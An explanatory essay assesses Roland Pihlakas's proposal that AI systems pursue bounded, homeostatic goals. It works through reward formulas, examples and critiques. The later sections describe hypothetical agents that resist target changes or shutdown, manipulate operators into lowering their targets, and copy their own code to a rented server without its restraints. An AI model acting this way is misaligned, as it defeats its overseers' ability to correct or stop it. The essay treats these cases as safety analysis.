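# Roland Pihlakas's case for homeostatic, bounded goals in AI alignment

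## What does Pihlakas propose, and why reject unbounded maximisation?

Roland Pihlakas is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Pihlakas proposes that these systems should aim to have enough of several things, instead of as much as possible of one. In the standard example, a person who eats twice the usual amount is still thirsty, and the extra food harms the body it was meant to feed. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas (2025) concludes from this that plenty of one thing does not make up for a lack of another, and that too much of a thing can be bad even by the standard of that thing alone.

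Homeostasis is the biologist's word for keeping a quantity, such as body temperature, within a healthy range by correcting both shortage and excess. The target value is the setpoint. A bounded objective follows this pattern: the agent does best at the setpoint and worse on either side of it. With an unbounded objective more always counts as better, as with money. (The later texts, such as Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, say "range-bounded" and "open-ended unbounded".)

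A maximiser is an agent that picks whatever action gives the highest expected score. An agent with a bounded objective can also be a maximiser, since its score is highest at the setpoint. Pihlakas objects specifically to maximising an objective that has no upper limit. Much writing on AI risk assumes an agent that does this, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, often produces one by default.

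### From a 2017 blog post to a research agenda

Pihlakas has a psychology degree from the University of Tartu, with a thesis on computational models of learning and planning, and works as a software architect specialising in combinatorial optimisation (finding the best arrangement of many separate choices, as in a staff roster). The proposal reflects both fields. Psychology deals with needs that can be satisfied, and optimisation software has always included constraints alongside the quantity it tries to improve. Pihlakas complains that reinforcement learning has often left constraints out. Pihlakas also reports having built homeostatic objectives into workforce-planning algorithms that have held up for 15 years. This is decent evidence that people can specify and use such objectives, but weaker evidence about agents that act in the world on their own.

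The idea first appeared in a 2017 Medium post, "Making AI less dangerous: Using homeostasis-based goal structures". A 2018 project proposal extended it to corrigibility, which Pihlakas uses to mean that an agent tolerates changes to its own objectives, and interruptibility, which he uses to mean that it tolerates changes others deliberately make to its surroundings. Another 2018 post discussed diminishing returns, where each further unit of something adds less value than the one before, and conjunctive goals, where an agent must meet every goal to a sufficient degree.

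Homeostasis then became less prominent in Pihlakas's work for a while. In 2021 Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, argued more broadly for giving a learning agent several objectives, so that each acts as a safety check on the others. An AI system that pursued human happiness alone might keep people in a "gilded cage", and a separate objective for human autonomy would count against that. The post mentions homeostatic objectives in one line, in a list of open questions, under the problem of using bounded and unbounded objectives together. In a November 2022 follow-up, Pihlakas and his co-authors considered which objectives such an agent should have, and preferred explicit safety goals, such as corrigibility, over a fixed list of human values.

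Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) published the technical side of that collaboration in a journal article, *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. They designed scoring functions based on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Pihlakas then built a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents, with support from the Foresight Institute and other funders. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents these worlds.

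The January 2025 essay condensed the Medium posts into a single argument. A December 2025 research agenda presents both homeostasis and diminishing returns as principles for training AI systems. In 2026 the work continues under the name Three Laws, a research collective that wants AI design to move from "maximise forever" to "maintain a healthy equilibrium".

### The arguments against maximising without limit

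The most familiar objection to an unbounded objective is that it has no stopping point. In the paperclip maximiser thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips keeps converting resources into paperclips because one more always improves its score. Pihlakas says that a homeostatic agent asked for 100 paperclips can stop at about 100. Worthy goals can cause the same problem just as easily if they are unbounded. Pihlakas imagines an AI system with an excessively strong safety constraint, which might spend the whole universe's resources on verifying that it is perfectly safe.

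*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) independently supports some kind of limit on optimisation. It argues that training never makes a model satisfy its stated objective exactly, and that no developer can turn everything they intend into a formal objective. Under strong optimisation, these gaps are liable to cause the failures described by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will cause such failures, the paper calls for a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

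This only partly supports Pihlakas's case. A setpoint protects against overshooting if it lies short of the breaking point, so somebody has to know roughly where that point is. Doctors know this for body temperature, but nobody knows it for something like economic output. A bounded objective can also fail when the agent hits its target exactly. For example, a nursing robot could meet its setpoint by warming the thermometer to 37 degrees, which does nothing for the patient. Pihlakas therefore goes too far in the 2025 essay by writing that extra objectives make Goodhart failures more likely only when they are unbounded and the designer adds them up linearly. Pihlakas is more careful in the paper on simulated worlds, writing that bounded objectives "arguably" reduce such failures.

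The usual way to give an agent several objectives is linear aggregation, a weighted sum in which a surplus of one can always offset a shortage of another. Pihlakas argues that this often leads the agent to maximise whichever objective is most convenient. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has ten hours and can gather three units of food or two units of water in each. With equal weights, ten hours of food score 30, while an even split scores 15 plus 10, or 25, so the agent gathers only food and never drinks. Changing the weights never makes it prefer a mix. At a water weight of 1.5, every division of the hours scores the same, and at anything higher the agent gathers only water and starves.

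The example depends on food and water coming in at a steady rate. If food became harder to find as the agent ate, even a plain sum could favour switching to water at some point, though not because of thirst. Pihlakas's "often" is therefore about right. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects language models, and cite a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, which they read as combining helpfulness and harmlessness by linear weighting. That paper is old by the field's standards, so it is weak evidence of how companies train their models now.

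Pihlakas's most distinctive objection seems to be that maximisation misdescribes the needs themselves. Pihlakas argues that excess harms "the very same objective", whereas warnings about maximisers usually concern side effects, where the agent achieves its goal but damages something else. Suppose a care robot earns a reward for every meal its patient eats. Even if its designers added a penalty for every kind of damage to the furniture, the budget and the neighbours, the robot would still overfeed the patient, because the reward for meals keeps rising after the patient has had enough.

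Unbounded goals also set agents against one another. If two agents each want as much as possible of the same resource, whatever one takes is a loss to the other, however much there is. If each wants only a limited amount, they have no reason to fight over it once there is enough for both. Pihlakas connects this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets so much satisfaction from every resource that a rule of maximising total satisfaction would give it everything. Pihlakas hypothesises that homeostatic goals remove the motive to become one. This is plausible when resources are ample, but agents with bounded goals would still compete when there isn't enough for all of them.

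Finally, Pihlakas argues that people would find it hard to change a maximiser's goal later. An agent whose score could climb forever stands to lose all of that future score if people give it a new goal. An agent already near its setpoints has much less to lose, though it still has a small reason to resist.

### Accuracy and safety

Some of these arguments concern human needs, and others concern how an agent behaves. The care robot goes wrong because it misrepresents what the patient needs, while competition and resistance to change can arise however an agent represents anyone's needs. Pihlakas deliberately separates the two subjects, calling them alignment and safety, and claims that homeostasis helps with both. The alignment claim is that human needs have an optimal zone, so an AI system serving people has to represent them that way. The safety claim is that an agent whose own goals are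 bounded has less to gain from extreme actions and so does less damage.

An AI system can represent human needs correctly without having a bounded goal, and the reverse is also possible. A system that tries to maximise the number of people whose food, warmth and company are all at their setpoints describes each person's needs correctly, but its goal is unbounded and has the problems that come with that. An agent whose task is to steal exactly 50 credit cards and then stop has misaligned values, but the harm it does is limited. These examples are not Pihlakas's, but they show why evidence for one claim should not automatically count as evidence for the other.

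The accuracy claim is well supported for food, water and temperature. Pihlakas says that harmful excess "seems to apply to most or even all biological objectives", and extends the pattern to social contact and novelty. A person may have had enough novelty for today and want more tomorrow, so Pihlakas treats it as limited in rate but not in lifetime total. The December 2025 agenda suggests that "perhaps" fairness, safety and efficiency have comfortable ranges too. Evidence from physiology can't support that suggestion, so someone would have to explain what an excess of fairness is and whom it hurts.

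### Stricter than mild optimisation, and looser about money

Researchers had already proposed restrained agents under the general name of mild optimisation, in which an agent stops at a good enough result instead of seeking the best one. Pihlakas calls the active avoidance of "too much" a significantly stricter principle that partly overlaps with mild optimisation. In the earlier example of an order for 100 paperclips, an agent whose goal is to have at least 100 doesn't need to make 10,000, but its goal doesn't penalise the extra ones. For a homeostatic agent, the surplus of 9,900 is a large error. The principle is stricter than diminishing returns for the same reason, since a curve of diminishing returns flattens out but never turns down.

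Homeostasis is "stricter" than mild optimisation about results, but mild optimisation is largely about effort. An agent could put enormous effort into reaching its setpoint, constantly measuring and correcting, and still obey the ban on excess. Pihlakas more or less accepts this. Replying to a reader who worried that lazy agents might build tireless ones, Pihlakas wrote that homeostasis does not have to mean "laziness and sloppiness in everything", and that it is mainly about the target value. A designer who wants an agent to limit its effort as well as meet its target probably needs both homeostasis and mild optimisation.

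Some goals in Pihlakas's scheme have no setpoint, such as making money and building up protection against future risks. These are instrumental objectives, worth having for what they make possible, whereas food and warmth are ultimate needs. Pihlakas suggests that the difference comes from storage, since people can save money ahead of time but can't eat next month's meals today. The agenda therefore applies homeostasis to ultimate needs and diminishing returns to instrumental goals. Each further unit of money is worth less than the last, so the agent eventually gains more by pursuing other goals. Here Pihlakas borrows from economics, which commonly describes people as preferring a fair amount of everything to extremes in a few things.

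Combining homeostatic goals with goals that have diminishing returns makes the proposal more believable as an account of human wants. It also weakens the claim that the agent's goals are bounded, because for some of them more is still always better, if only slightly. Whether the agent stays moderate depends on how fast those returns diminish and how heavily its other needs weigh against them.

### What organisms do with their surplus

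Pihlakas uses biology as evidence as well as illustration. One reason the agenda gives for confidence is that living things have succeeded through homeostasis for millions of years and seldom fixate on one factor. Pihlakas does not directly address the objection that organisms often have very large effects on the world outside while regulating their inner state, and that staying stable sometimes requires those effects. Squirrels hoard food, beavers dam streams and flood the surrounding land to keep the water by their lodges at a useful depth, and people burn a great deal of fuel to keep their rooms at 20 degrees.

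Reproduction is even harder to fit into the analogy. Each bacterium in a dish keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits, but the colony doubles until the food runs out, with no setpoint for the number of descendants. Pihlakas's own writing comes closest to this objection in an aside in the 2021 post, where Smith and colleagues remark that individual organisms have many objectives "even though life/the evolutionary process is not" multi-objective. They draw no conclusion from this, but it matters for the analogy because homeostasis may be what kept organisms alive long enough to breed and compete. If so, its long record of success is not evidence of restraint.

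Pihlakas's scheme partly answers this. Hoarding is an instrumental goal, so diminishing returns should curb it. Pihlakas suggests that humanity may have an intrinsic need to expand, even beyond Earth, but that the growth has to be sustainable, which limits its speed and not its eventual size. Pihlakas also warns that a need the agent can never satisfy can become a "negative utility monster", an objective that takes up all of the agent's attention because it is always furthest from its target. The agent must sometimes give up such an objective. Animals rarely do that with hunger, so here the design has to differ from the animal homeostasis it is modelled on.

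None of these answers addresses selection between AI systems. If companies copy and deploy whichever systems gain the most, those with bounded goals, however well they regulate themselves, may lose out to unbounded ones. Pihlakas acknowledges this risk in the agenda, noting that unbounded AI systems could come to dominate more cooperative ones because they strive harder for power. A setpoint inside the agent cannot prevent that, so the people who decide which systems to build and run would have to impose the restraint.

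## How are bounded goals written down and combined?

An agent can aim for "enough" only if its designer turns the word into a score. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* suggests a simple formula:

reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

The letter i numbers the objectives, so objective 1 might be food and objective 2 water. Targetᵢ is the setpoint of objective i, and actualᵢ is the amount the agent has now. The weight wᵢ is a positive number, larger for objectives that matter more. The sign Σ means that the agent calculates this term for every objective and adds the results. Squaring makes a shortage of 3 count the same as an excess of 3, and makes one large gap reduce the reward more than several small gaps of the same total size. The minus sign makes zero the highest possible reward, which the agent gets only when every objective is exactly on target.

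Safety goals fit the same formula. For example, the number of people harmed has a target of zero. Pihlakas compares the formula with regression, the statistical method that fits a line to data by minimizing the squared errors. Squaring discourages a line that passes close to most points but misses a few badly, and Pihlakas wants the formula to discourage a system from meeting most objectives while missing a few badly.

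Pihlakas gives no worked example, but a small one shows how the formula behaves. Suppose food and water each have a setpoint of 10 and a weight of 1, and the agent has 12 units to split between them. With 10 of food and 2 of water, the food is on target and the water is 8 short, so the score is −64. With 6 of each, both are 4 short, so the score is −32. A plain sum would be 12 for both splits.

Closing a gap of d by one unit gains d² − (d − 1)², or 2d − 1 points. Starting from 10 units of food and 2 of water, another unit of water therefore gains 15 points, while giving up a unit of food loses only 1. The agent keeps moving units from food to water until the two gaps match.

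Excess also lowers the score. An agent with 20 of food and 10 of water scores −100, the same as if it had no food. Few real needs are that symmetrical. People usually survive a week of drinking twice as much water as they need, but not a week without any. Designers could weight shortage and excess differently, and Pihlakas allows for functions other than the square.

The reward has a ceiling but no floor, so "bounded" describes only the best case. Pihlakas's research agenda acknowledges the lack of a floor, describing the losses as "unbounded and even exponential", but squared penalties don't grow exponentially. Doubling a gap from 10 to 20 raises the squared penalty from 100 to 400, while an exponential penalty, eᵈ, would rise from about 22,000 to about 485 million. An agent can't have less than no food, so in this example the penalty for a food shortage is at most 100 points, but the penalty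 for excess has no limit.

### Goals with no setpoint

For goals such as money, Pihlakas usually represents diminishing returns with a logarithm. One version scores each goal as ln(1 + amount), so an amount of zero scores zero. When the scores for two goods are added, twelve units of one and none of the other score ln 13 + ln 1, or about 2.56, while six of each score 2 × ln 7, or about 3.89.

| Amounts of the two goods | Plain sum | Squared deviations, setpoints of 10 | Logarithms |
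|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 12 | −104 | 2.56 |
| 10 and 2 | 12 | −64 | 3.50 |
| 6 and 6 | 12 | −32 | 3.89 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 0 | 4.80 |
| 20 and 10 | 30 | −100 | 5.44 |

The same split of 12 units scores best with both squares and logarithms. In the last row, adding ten units of one good makes the squared score much worse but improves the logarithmic one.

Pihlakas distinguishes balancing within one objective, which means keeping it near its target, from balancing across objectives, which means not letting one get far ahead of another. Logarithms provide only balance across objectives. For example, an agent with 20 units each of food and water has balanced the two perfectly but has far too much of both.

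For unbounded goals, Pihlakas describes balance as roughly equal utility across objectives after applying the curve. This balance gives the highest total utility only if the goals take about the same effort to advance. Suppose a unit of savings takes one hour to earn, a spare part takes two hours to make, and the agent has nine hours. Three of each gives equal utilities and a total of 2.77. Five units of savings and two spare parts give 2.89, so an agent that maximises the total will choose the unequal mix.

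The agenda predicts that when an agent has both kinds of goal, losses on the homeostatic ones will dominate. This is true for large gaps. With equal weights, a food gap of 3 subtracts 9 points, and a rich agent would have to become about 8,000 times richer to make up for it. But near the setpoint, a gap of 0.1 subtracts only 0.01 points, which a 1 per cent rise in wealth offsets. An agent that can trade food for money will therefore settle slightly short of its food target, by an amount that depends on the weights.

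A reader of the 2021 post by Smith and colleagues asked whether this approach was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. Mathematically it is, since the agent still maximises one number. The same reader noted that keeping the scores separate lets people inspect them and change how they are combined while the agent is running. Both help with oversight, but a plain weighted sum would also allow them if its component scores were exposed.

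### Does the formula make every need count?

A sum of squares only approximates the conjunctive objectives that Pihlakas wants. For example, a left shoe is useless without a right one, so the number of pairs equals the smaller of the two counts. Suppose the setpoints are ten left shoes and ten right shoes. Five of each makes five pairs and scores −50. Ten left and three right makes only three pairs but scores −49, so the agent prefers it, because having the right number of left shoes partly offsets the shortage of right ones.

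The problem grows with the number of objectives. A hundred needs that are each one unit off target add up to a penalty of 100, the same as one need with a setpoint of 10 that the agent ignores completely. Pihlakas points out a related error in how designers group measurements. If a company underpays each of 100 women by one unit, the squared gaps add up to 100 when the designer measures each woman separately, but the penalty is 10,000 when the designer measures a single gap of 100 for women as a group. Pihlakas warns that splitting a large discrepancy into many small ones can hide it, unless the designer also measures it at the higher level.

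Scoring the agent by its worst-served objective would be a true conjunction. This works for a pair of shoes, but it works badly for needs that have some value separately. If the score is the smaller of the food and water amounts, and water is stuck at 2, the agent gains nothing by raising food from 2 to 10.

Higher powers offer a compromise. With fourth powers in place of squares, ten left shoes and three right shoes score −2,401, while five of each score −1,250, so the agent prefers the five pairs. As the power rises, the largest gap has more influence on the ranking. Smith and colleagues called their version "soft maximin" because it gives extra weight to the worst result without ignoring the others.

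Every version depends on the units. If a designer switches from measuring water in litres to decilitres, each water gap becomes ten times larger and its penalty a hundred times larger, even though the agent's need for water hasn't changed. The 2021 post lists this calibration problem as unsolved and says some choice of relative scale is unavoidable. Dividing each gap by its setpoint would remove the units, but it would treat a 10 per cent shortage of food as being as bad as a 10 per cent shortage of water.

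A wrong setpoint can do even more damage. If someone types 100 instead of 10 as the water target, the water gap stays larger than the food gap however the agent divides its 12 units, so it gives all 12 to water and none to food. A plain weighted sum has other faults, but it can't fail in this way. The agenda acknowledges that naming an objective is no longer enough and that its target must be reasonable too.

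### Can more objectives make Goodhart's law worse?

Pihlakas blames unbounded goals and linear addition for the Goodhart failures that extra objectives can bring. This explanation is right for one kind of failure, in which the agent pursues a roughly correct measure much too far.

The blog post *When Goodharting is optimal* illustrates this with a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions is correct. One rewards every turn in the left-hand square, the other every turn in the right-hand square, and the robot thinks the first is slightly more likely. If the rewards are linear, that slight difference is enough to make going left and staying there forever the best plan. If each reward has even mild diminishing returns, and the robot values later turns slightly less, the best plan involves visiting both squares repeatedly.

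The post adds that the correct reward function has to be among the candidates, with a probability that isn't unfairly low. This matters for Pihlakas's claim because, if the correct function is missing, diminishing returns only spread the robot's effort over several wrong ones.

A setpoint has the same limit, as with the nursing robot and its warmed thermometer, though it does reduce the waste. Suppose a food sensor also counts empty packets. Neither an agent with an unbounded food goal nor one with a setpoint of 10 would give the person in the house anything to eat, but the first would fill the house with empty packets, while the second would stop at ten.

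Adding objectives makes errors like this more likely under any formula, because each objective brings another measure that could be wrong. If each measure independently has a 5 per cent chance of being badly wrong, an agent with 20 measures has about a 64 per cent chance of having at least one that is badly wrong. The squared formula is also especially sensitive to errors that make things look bad. A water gauge stuck at zero would keep drawing effort away from needs the agent could meet, because reducing the largest gap always appears to bring the largest gain. A linear agent is more sensitive to errors that make an objective look easy.

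Adding objectives can also help, since a correct measure of health could catch the mistake about packaging. But Smith and colleagues warned that the possible combinations multiply with each added objective, so people may not find such an agent easier to predict. Whether an extra objective reduces Goodhart failures probably depends on whether its errors are independent of the others', and bounding the objective doesn't ensure that they are.

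### Switching tasks, ranking rules and giving up

Pihlakas lists several problems that a designer has to solve outside the formula, including how often the agent should change tasks. An agent that tries to keep food and water balanced at every moment will run back and forth and gather too little of both. Suppose the sources are an hour's walk apart, each yields one unit an hour, and the agent has ten hours. If it switches once, it can end with 5 units of food and 4 of water, for a score of −61. If it switches after every unit, it spends half its time walking and ends with 3 units of food and 2 of water, for a score of −113.

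An agent that plans the whole day can find the better schedule, but one that always works on the larger gap will switch too often, because gathering food soon makes water the larger gap. The designer also has to decide whether to square each day's gap or the average gap. An agent that is 8 units short of water on Monday and on target on Tuesday has the same average gap as one that is 4 short on both days. Squaring each day's gap gives a total penalty of 64 for the first agent and 32 for the second, while squaring the average gives 16 for both. In a comment on the 2021 post, Pihlakas made a similar distinction and noted that transforming each moment's reward is fairer to individual moments but slows learning.

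Another problem is how firm the safety rules should be. In the squared formula, a safety goal is a soft constraint, which the agent will break slightly for a large enough benefit. A task worth 50 points justifies a violation of size 7, which carries a penalty of 49, but not one of size 8, which carries a penalty of 64. Pihlakas likes this behaviour for many safety goals, because the penalty grows quickly enough to rule out large violations in most cases. But the penalty for any violation is finite, so an unbounded linear reward for the agent's work could eventually outweigh it.

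For a rule such as not killing people, Pihlakas considers either an extremely high weight or lexicographic priority. Under lexicographic priority, the agent compares options by the most important objective first and looks at the next one only to break a tie, so no amount of profit can justify breaking the rule. The drawback is that even the smallest improvement in the top objective outweighs everything below it. A hospital robot might leave every patient unfed while it reduced a one-in-a-billion risk to one in two billion.

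Pihlakas's remedy is to put every objective where an extreme loss would be unacceptable into the top group, and let the agent make trade-offs within that group. Pihlakas reports using a similar arrangement in workforce planning, where safety goals were hard constraints on performance but could be traded off against one another. This is sensible, although the top group then needs weights and units, and all the calibration problems return there. The agenda, however, says homeostatic objectives "probably" don't need strict ranking.

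Some choices can't be split. If food comes only in crates of 12, water only in barrels of 12, and the agent can carry one container, it can bring either 12 units of food and no water or 12 units of water and no food. Both options score −104. Six of each would score higher, but that isn't available. If the agent makes the trip every day, it can alternate, which brings back the question of how often to switch. If it can go only once, somebody will go without, and the designer needs another way to decide who.

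A target that effort can't move the agent towards at all causes little trouble if the agent is well informed, because working on it gains nothing. The danger comes from a distant target that the agent can approach only very slowly. Suppose a third need is 100 units off target and takes eight units of effort to improve by one. Closing that unit gains 199 points, or almost 25 per unit of effort, while the first unit of food gains 19. The agent therefore spends all 12 units of effort on the third need, which narrows its gap from 100 to 98.5 and leaves food and water at zero.

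Pihlakas offers no rule for when the agent should give up on such an objective. A designer could cap the penalty for any single objective, but the agent would then stop trying to close any gap large enough to reach the cap, including serious ones that it could have closed with sustained effort.

Debts cause a similar imbalance. The logarithm of 1 plus the amount is undefined when the amount is −1 or lower, so goals like money need a different curve for losses. Smith and colleagues used ln(1 + x) for gains and 1 − e⁻ˣ for losses. Here the penalty really is exponential. A debt of 5 units carries a penalty of about 147 points, more than having no food at all in the earlier example. The agenda acknowledges that such losses could overwhelm the homeostatic goals and cause runaway behaviour. Pihlakas wants a concave curve so that larger losses hurt progressively more, but other concave curves would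 also do this. For example, x − x²/2 would join the logarithm just as smoothly and give the same debt a penalty of 17.5.

### Rewarding improvement instead of position

Neuroscientists had developed a similar formula a decade earlier to explain how animals learn to keep their bodies stable. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) defines an animal's "drive" as its distance from its setpoints, and its reward as the amount by which an action reduces that distance. Pihlakas's formula instead penalizes the remaining distance. If the drive is the squared distance, an agent that moves from 8 units short to 7 units short gets −49 from Pihlakas's formula and +15 (64 − 49) from Keramati and Gutkin's.

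Rewarding improvement has a potential flaw. Over a whole journey the gains and losses cancel, so that only the start and the end count. An animal could starve for a month, eat its way back to health, and collect the same total as one that stayed well fed. Keramati and Gutkin proved that discounting, which makes later rewards worth less than earlier ones, removes the flaw. The reason is visible in a simple version with separate time steps. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and γ the factor by which each step of delay shrinks a reward. The discounted rewards then add up to

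D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so when γ is below 1 it maximises reward by minimising the discounted sum of later drives. When γ equals 1, the second term vanishes and the agent has no reason to avoid the month of starvation. Pihlakas's formula gives it that reason even without discounting, because it penalises the gap at every moment. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) likewise trains a simulated animal to minimise its accumulated drive directly, in a world where its internal state keeps changing even while it rests.

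The two approaches also differ in how needs affect one another. In Pihlakas's formula, a unit of water is worth the same however hungry the agent is. Keramati and Gutkin raise each gap to a power, add the results and take a root of the total, with the power larger than the root. One effect is that a severe need reduces the value of satisfying any other. Keramati and Gutkin intended this, since hungry animals lose interest in sex and, as the two remark, nobody plays chess on an empty stomach.

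That feature may be a liability when a need can never be satisfied. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, trained agents in a small grid world to keep four internal quantities at a setpoint of 5. Halfway through training, they fixed one quantity at 20. An agent with a single network no longer controlled the other three well and didn't clearly recover. An agent that had a separate learner for each need and chose actions by adding up their estimates kept the other three steady.

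The single network had never been exposed to a value of 20, and that alone may have been enough to disrupt its behavior. The reward formula may also have contributed. Dulberg and colleagues used fourth powers and a square root, so closing a gap of 1 gives a reward of 1 if the other needs are on target. When one quantity is stuck 15 units too high, closing the same gap gives a reward of only about 0.002. The separate learners avoided this problem because each had its own reward. Pihlakas's formula also avoids it because it takes no root of the total, so a need that can't be met doesn't change the reward for meeting the others.

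## Would such an agent stop, accept correction and stay moderate?

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* predicts that an agent with bounded goals would rest once it had reached all its targets, because it would have nothing left to improve. The stakes of any one objective would stay limited, because putting too much effort into one would push the agent off target on the others. The agent would accept new targets, and even shutdown, because it is designed to expect its targets to change. Goals such as "be agreeable" and "avoid harming the human operators" would work as a partial off switch. The agent's safety checks would also have diminishing returns.

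Pihlakas presents these as reasons the agent would be less dangerous, not as guarantees. Such an agent might still do something terrible to one person, but would be less likely to harm whole nations. The essay contains no calculations, but small ones are enough to test most of its predictions.

### Resting at 100 paperclips

Suppose an agent has to make 100 paperclips and loses points equal to the square of any shortage or excess. It makes them and counts 100. Its counting isn't perfect, so it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the true number is 99. The expected loss is 1 per cent of one point, or 0.01, so any check that would find and fix the mistake for less than 0.01 points is worth making.

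The agent can stop checking quickly. If each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt but deducts 0.0005 points, the first check gains 0.009 points before the deduction, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009, so the agent stops after two. Pihlakas is right that checking has diminishing returns, but the agent stops only because each check also deducts points.

How much a recount lowers the agent's score depends on its other objectives. Suppose a recount uses energy, which has its own setpoint. Using 0.05 units too much energy lowers the score by only 0.0025 points, because the squared penalty is almost flat near the setpoint. This flatness gives the agent little reason to correct small errors, but also little reason to avoid small extra efforts. A paperclip maximiser would have a reason not to recount, since it could be making more paperclips instead.

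Rare disasters give the agent as much reason to act as miscounts do. If thieves took all 100 paperclips, the penalty would be 10,000 points, so even a one-in-a-million chance of theft carries an expected penalty of 0.01. A tolerance band changes this very little. If any number from 95 to 105 counts as on target, the agent no longer has a reason to recount in case it has only 99. But a theft would still leave it 95 short of the band, for a penalty of 9,025. The expected penalty would be 0.009 instead of 0.01, so the agent would have nearly as much reason to build a vault as before.

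The general argument is older than Pihlakas's essay. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI system with a limited goal could still take extreme measures to make sure it had reached that goal. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that agents that settle for a good enough result, called satisficers, have reason to become maximisers.

In *faul sname's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that homeostatic agents that act to lower the chance of future imbalance are unbounded maximisers "under a paper-thin disguise". The commenter adds that homeostatic agents that don't act this way probably aren't powerful, because a powerful agent is one that can steer distant parts of the world.

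In the paperclip example, the agent can gain at most about 0.02 points from all its recounting and guarding, so it won't accept a bigger loss than that on anything else it values. An agent that could gain a million points from a million more paperclips might accept a very large loss to get them. This limit on acceptable losses is a real advantage, and it is the best reading of Pihlakas's claim about bounded stakes.

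This argument has two limits. First, the agent weighs only the harms that its objectives measure. If no objective covers the neighbours, a gain of 0.02 points is enough to justify any amount of damage to them. Second, the stakes are small only while the agent is safely near its targets. If the chance of theft were one in two, the expected loss would be 5,000 points, and the agent would have a strong reason to act drastically.

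A designer could tell the agent to ignore any expected gain below, say, 0.05 points. The agent in the example would then rest at once. Pihlakas may mean something like this when writing that meeting the target "just approximately" is often enough. But this is a rule about how the agent chooses actions, a form of mild optimisation, and it isn't part of the squared formula. An agent with this rule would also ignore a thousand separate risks worth 0.04 points each, although together they are worth 40 points.

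Having many objectives makes rest harder to reach. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied overall. If an agent has 20 objectives and each is independently on target 95 per cent of the time, all 20 are on target only about 36 per cent of the time. If one of its goals has no upper limit, such as making money, it never finishes. The prediction that the agent will rest therefore fits an agent with a few homeostatic goals much better than the mixed agent that Pihlakas recommends.

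### Accepting new targets and shutdown

Pihlakas compares the proposal to control theory, the engineering of systems such as thermostats, where operators routinely change setpoints. A thermostat accepts a new setting because it has no model of the person turning the dial, but an agent that plans ahead has such a model and can work out how a new setting would affect its score.

Suppose the agent has its 100 paperclips and an operator wants to raise the target to 150. If the agent judges the future by its present target, having 150 paperclips would lower its score by 2,500 points, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Raising the target to 101 would lower its score by only one point. The agent therefore has little reason to resist small corrections, but people will want to make large ones when something has gone badly wrong.

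The agent could instead judge each future by whatever target is in force at the time. Then it has no reason to resist a change of target, but it may have a reason to manipulate the operator into making one. With 90 paperclips and a target of 100, it can gain 100 points either by making ten more or by talking the operator into lowering the target to 90. Pihlakas recognises this danger, writing that the agent should neither resist changes to its targets nor induce them, and that the details still need working out. The formula takes the target as given and has no term for who may change it, so a designer has to add acceptance of new setpoints as a separate feature.

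Pihlakas argues that an agent that expects its targets to change will accept correction because it has little reason to plan far ahead. The argument works for plans that serve one particular target. If the target has a 10 per cent chance of changing each day, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 30 days, so a month-long scheme to defend it is rarely worthwhile. But the same uncertainty makes general-purpose resources more valuable. An agent that might get an order for 10,000 paperclips tomorrow has a reason to store wire, energy and money today.

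Expecting a change is also different from accepting it. In a comment on an earlier post, Pihlakas points out that setpoints change in biological systems too. Fever is a good example, but in a fever the body raises its own temperature setpoint. Animals don't usually cooperate with outsiders who try to change their temperature.

Once a customer has collected the 100 paperclips an agent was asked to make, the agent loses nothing by being shut down. Shutdown is harder for a homeostatic agent, which has to keep something in balance. Suppose a household's food store starts at its setpoint of 10 units and falls by one unit a day when the agent isn't refilling it. Each day, the agent loses points equal to the square of the shortfall. Over a ten-day shutdown it would lose 1 + 4 + 9 and so on up to 100, or 385 points in all, and it would lose another 100 every day after that, so its scoring gives it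 a substantial reason to stay on.

The partial off switch should help here. The agent will accept the ten-day shutdown only if disobeying would lose it more than 385 points on the objective "be agreeable". The designer therefore has to know roughly how large the other stakes could become before setting the weight. The objective "avoid harming the human operators" may even favor disobeying, because an operator who orders the shutdown may also need the food.

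Pihlakas would let the agent offer a few honest counterarguments, which seems right in a case like this. He also acknowledges that some systems become too important to switch off, and suggests that people could slow them down gradually instead, replacing "shutdown" with "chill down a bit". That would give someone else time to take over the shopping, and an agent that expects a replacement to keep the store full has no reason to resist.

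### The lazy agent and its tireless copy

The main exchange under the essay is about an agent that stays moderate itself but builds something that doesn't. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, raised the problem in the first comment. He imagines an AI system that wants only to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and that finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty, because that is too much work. But it can rent a server, copy its own code there and remove the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy then works without rest to raise the probability of success from 99.99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent.

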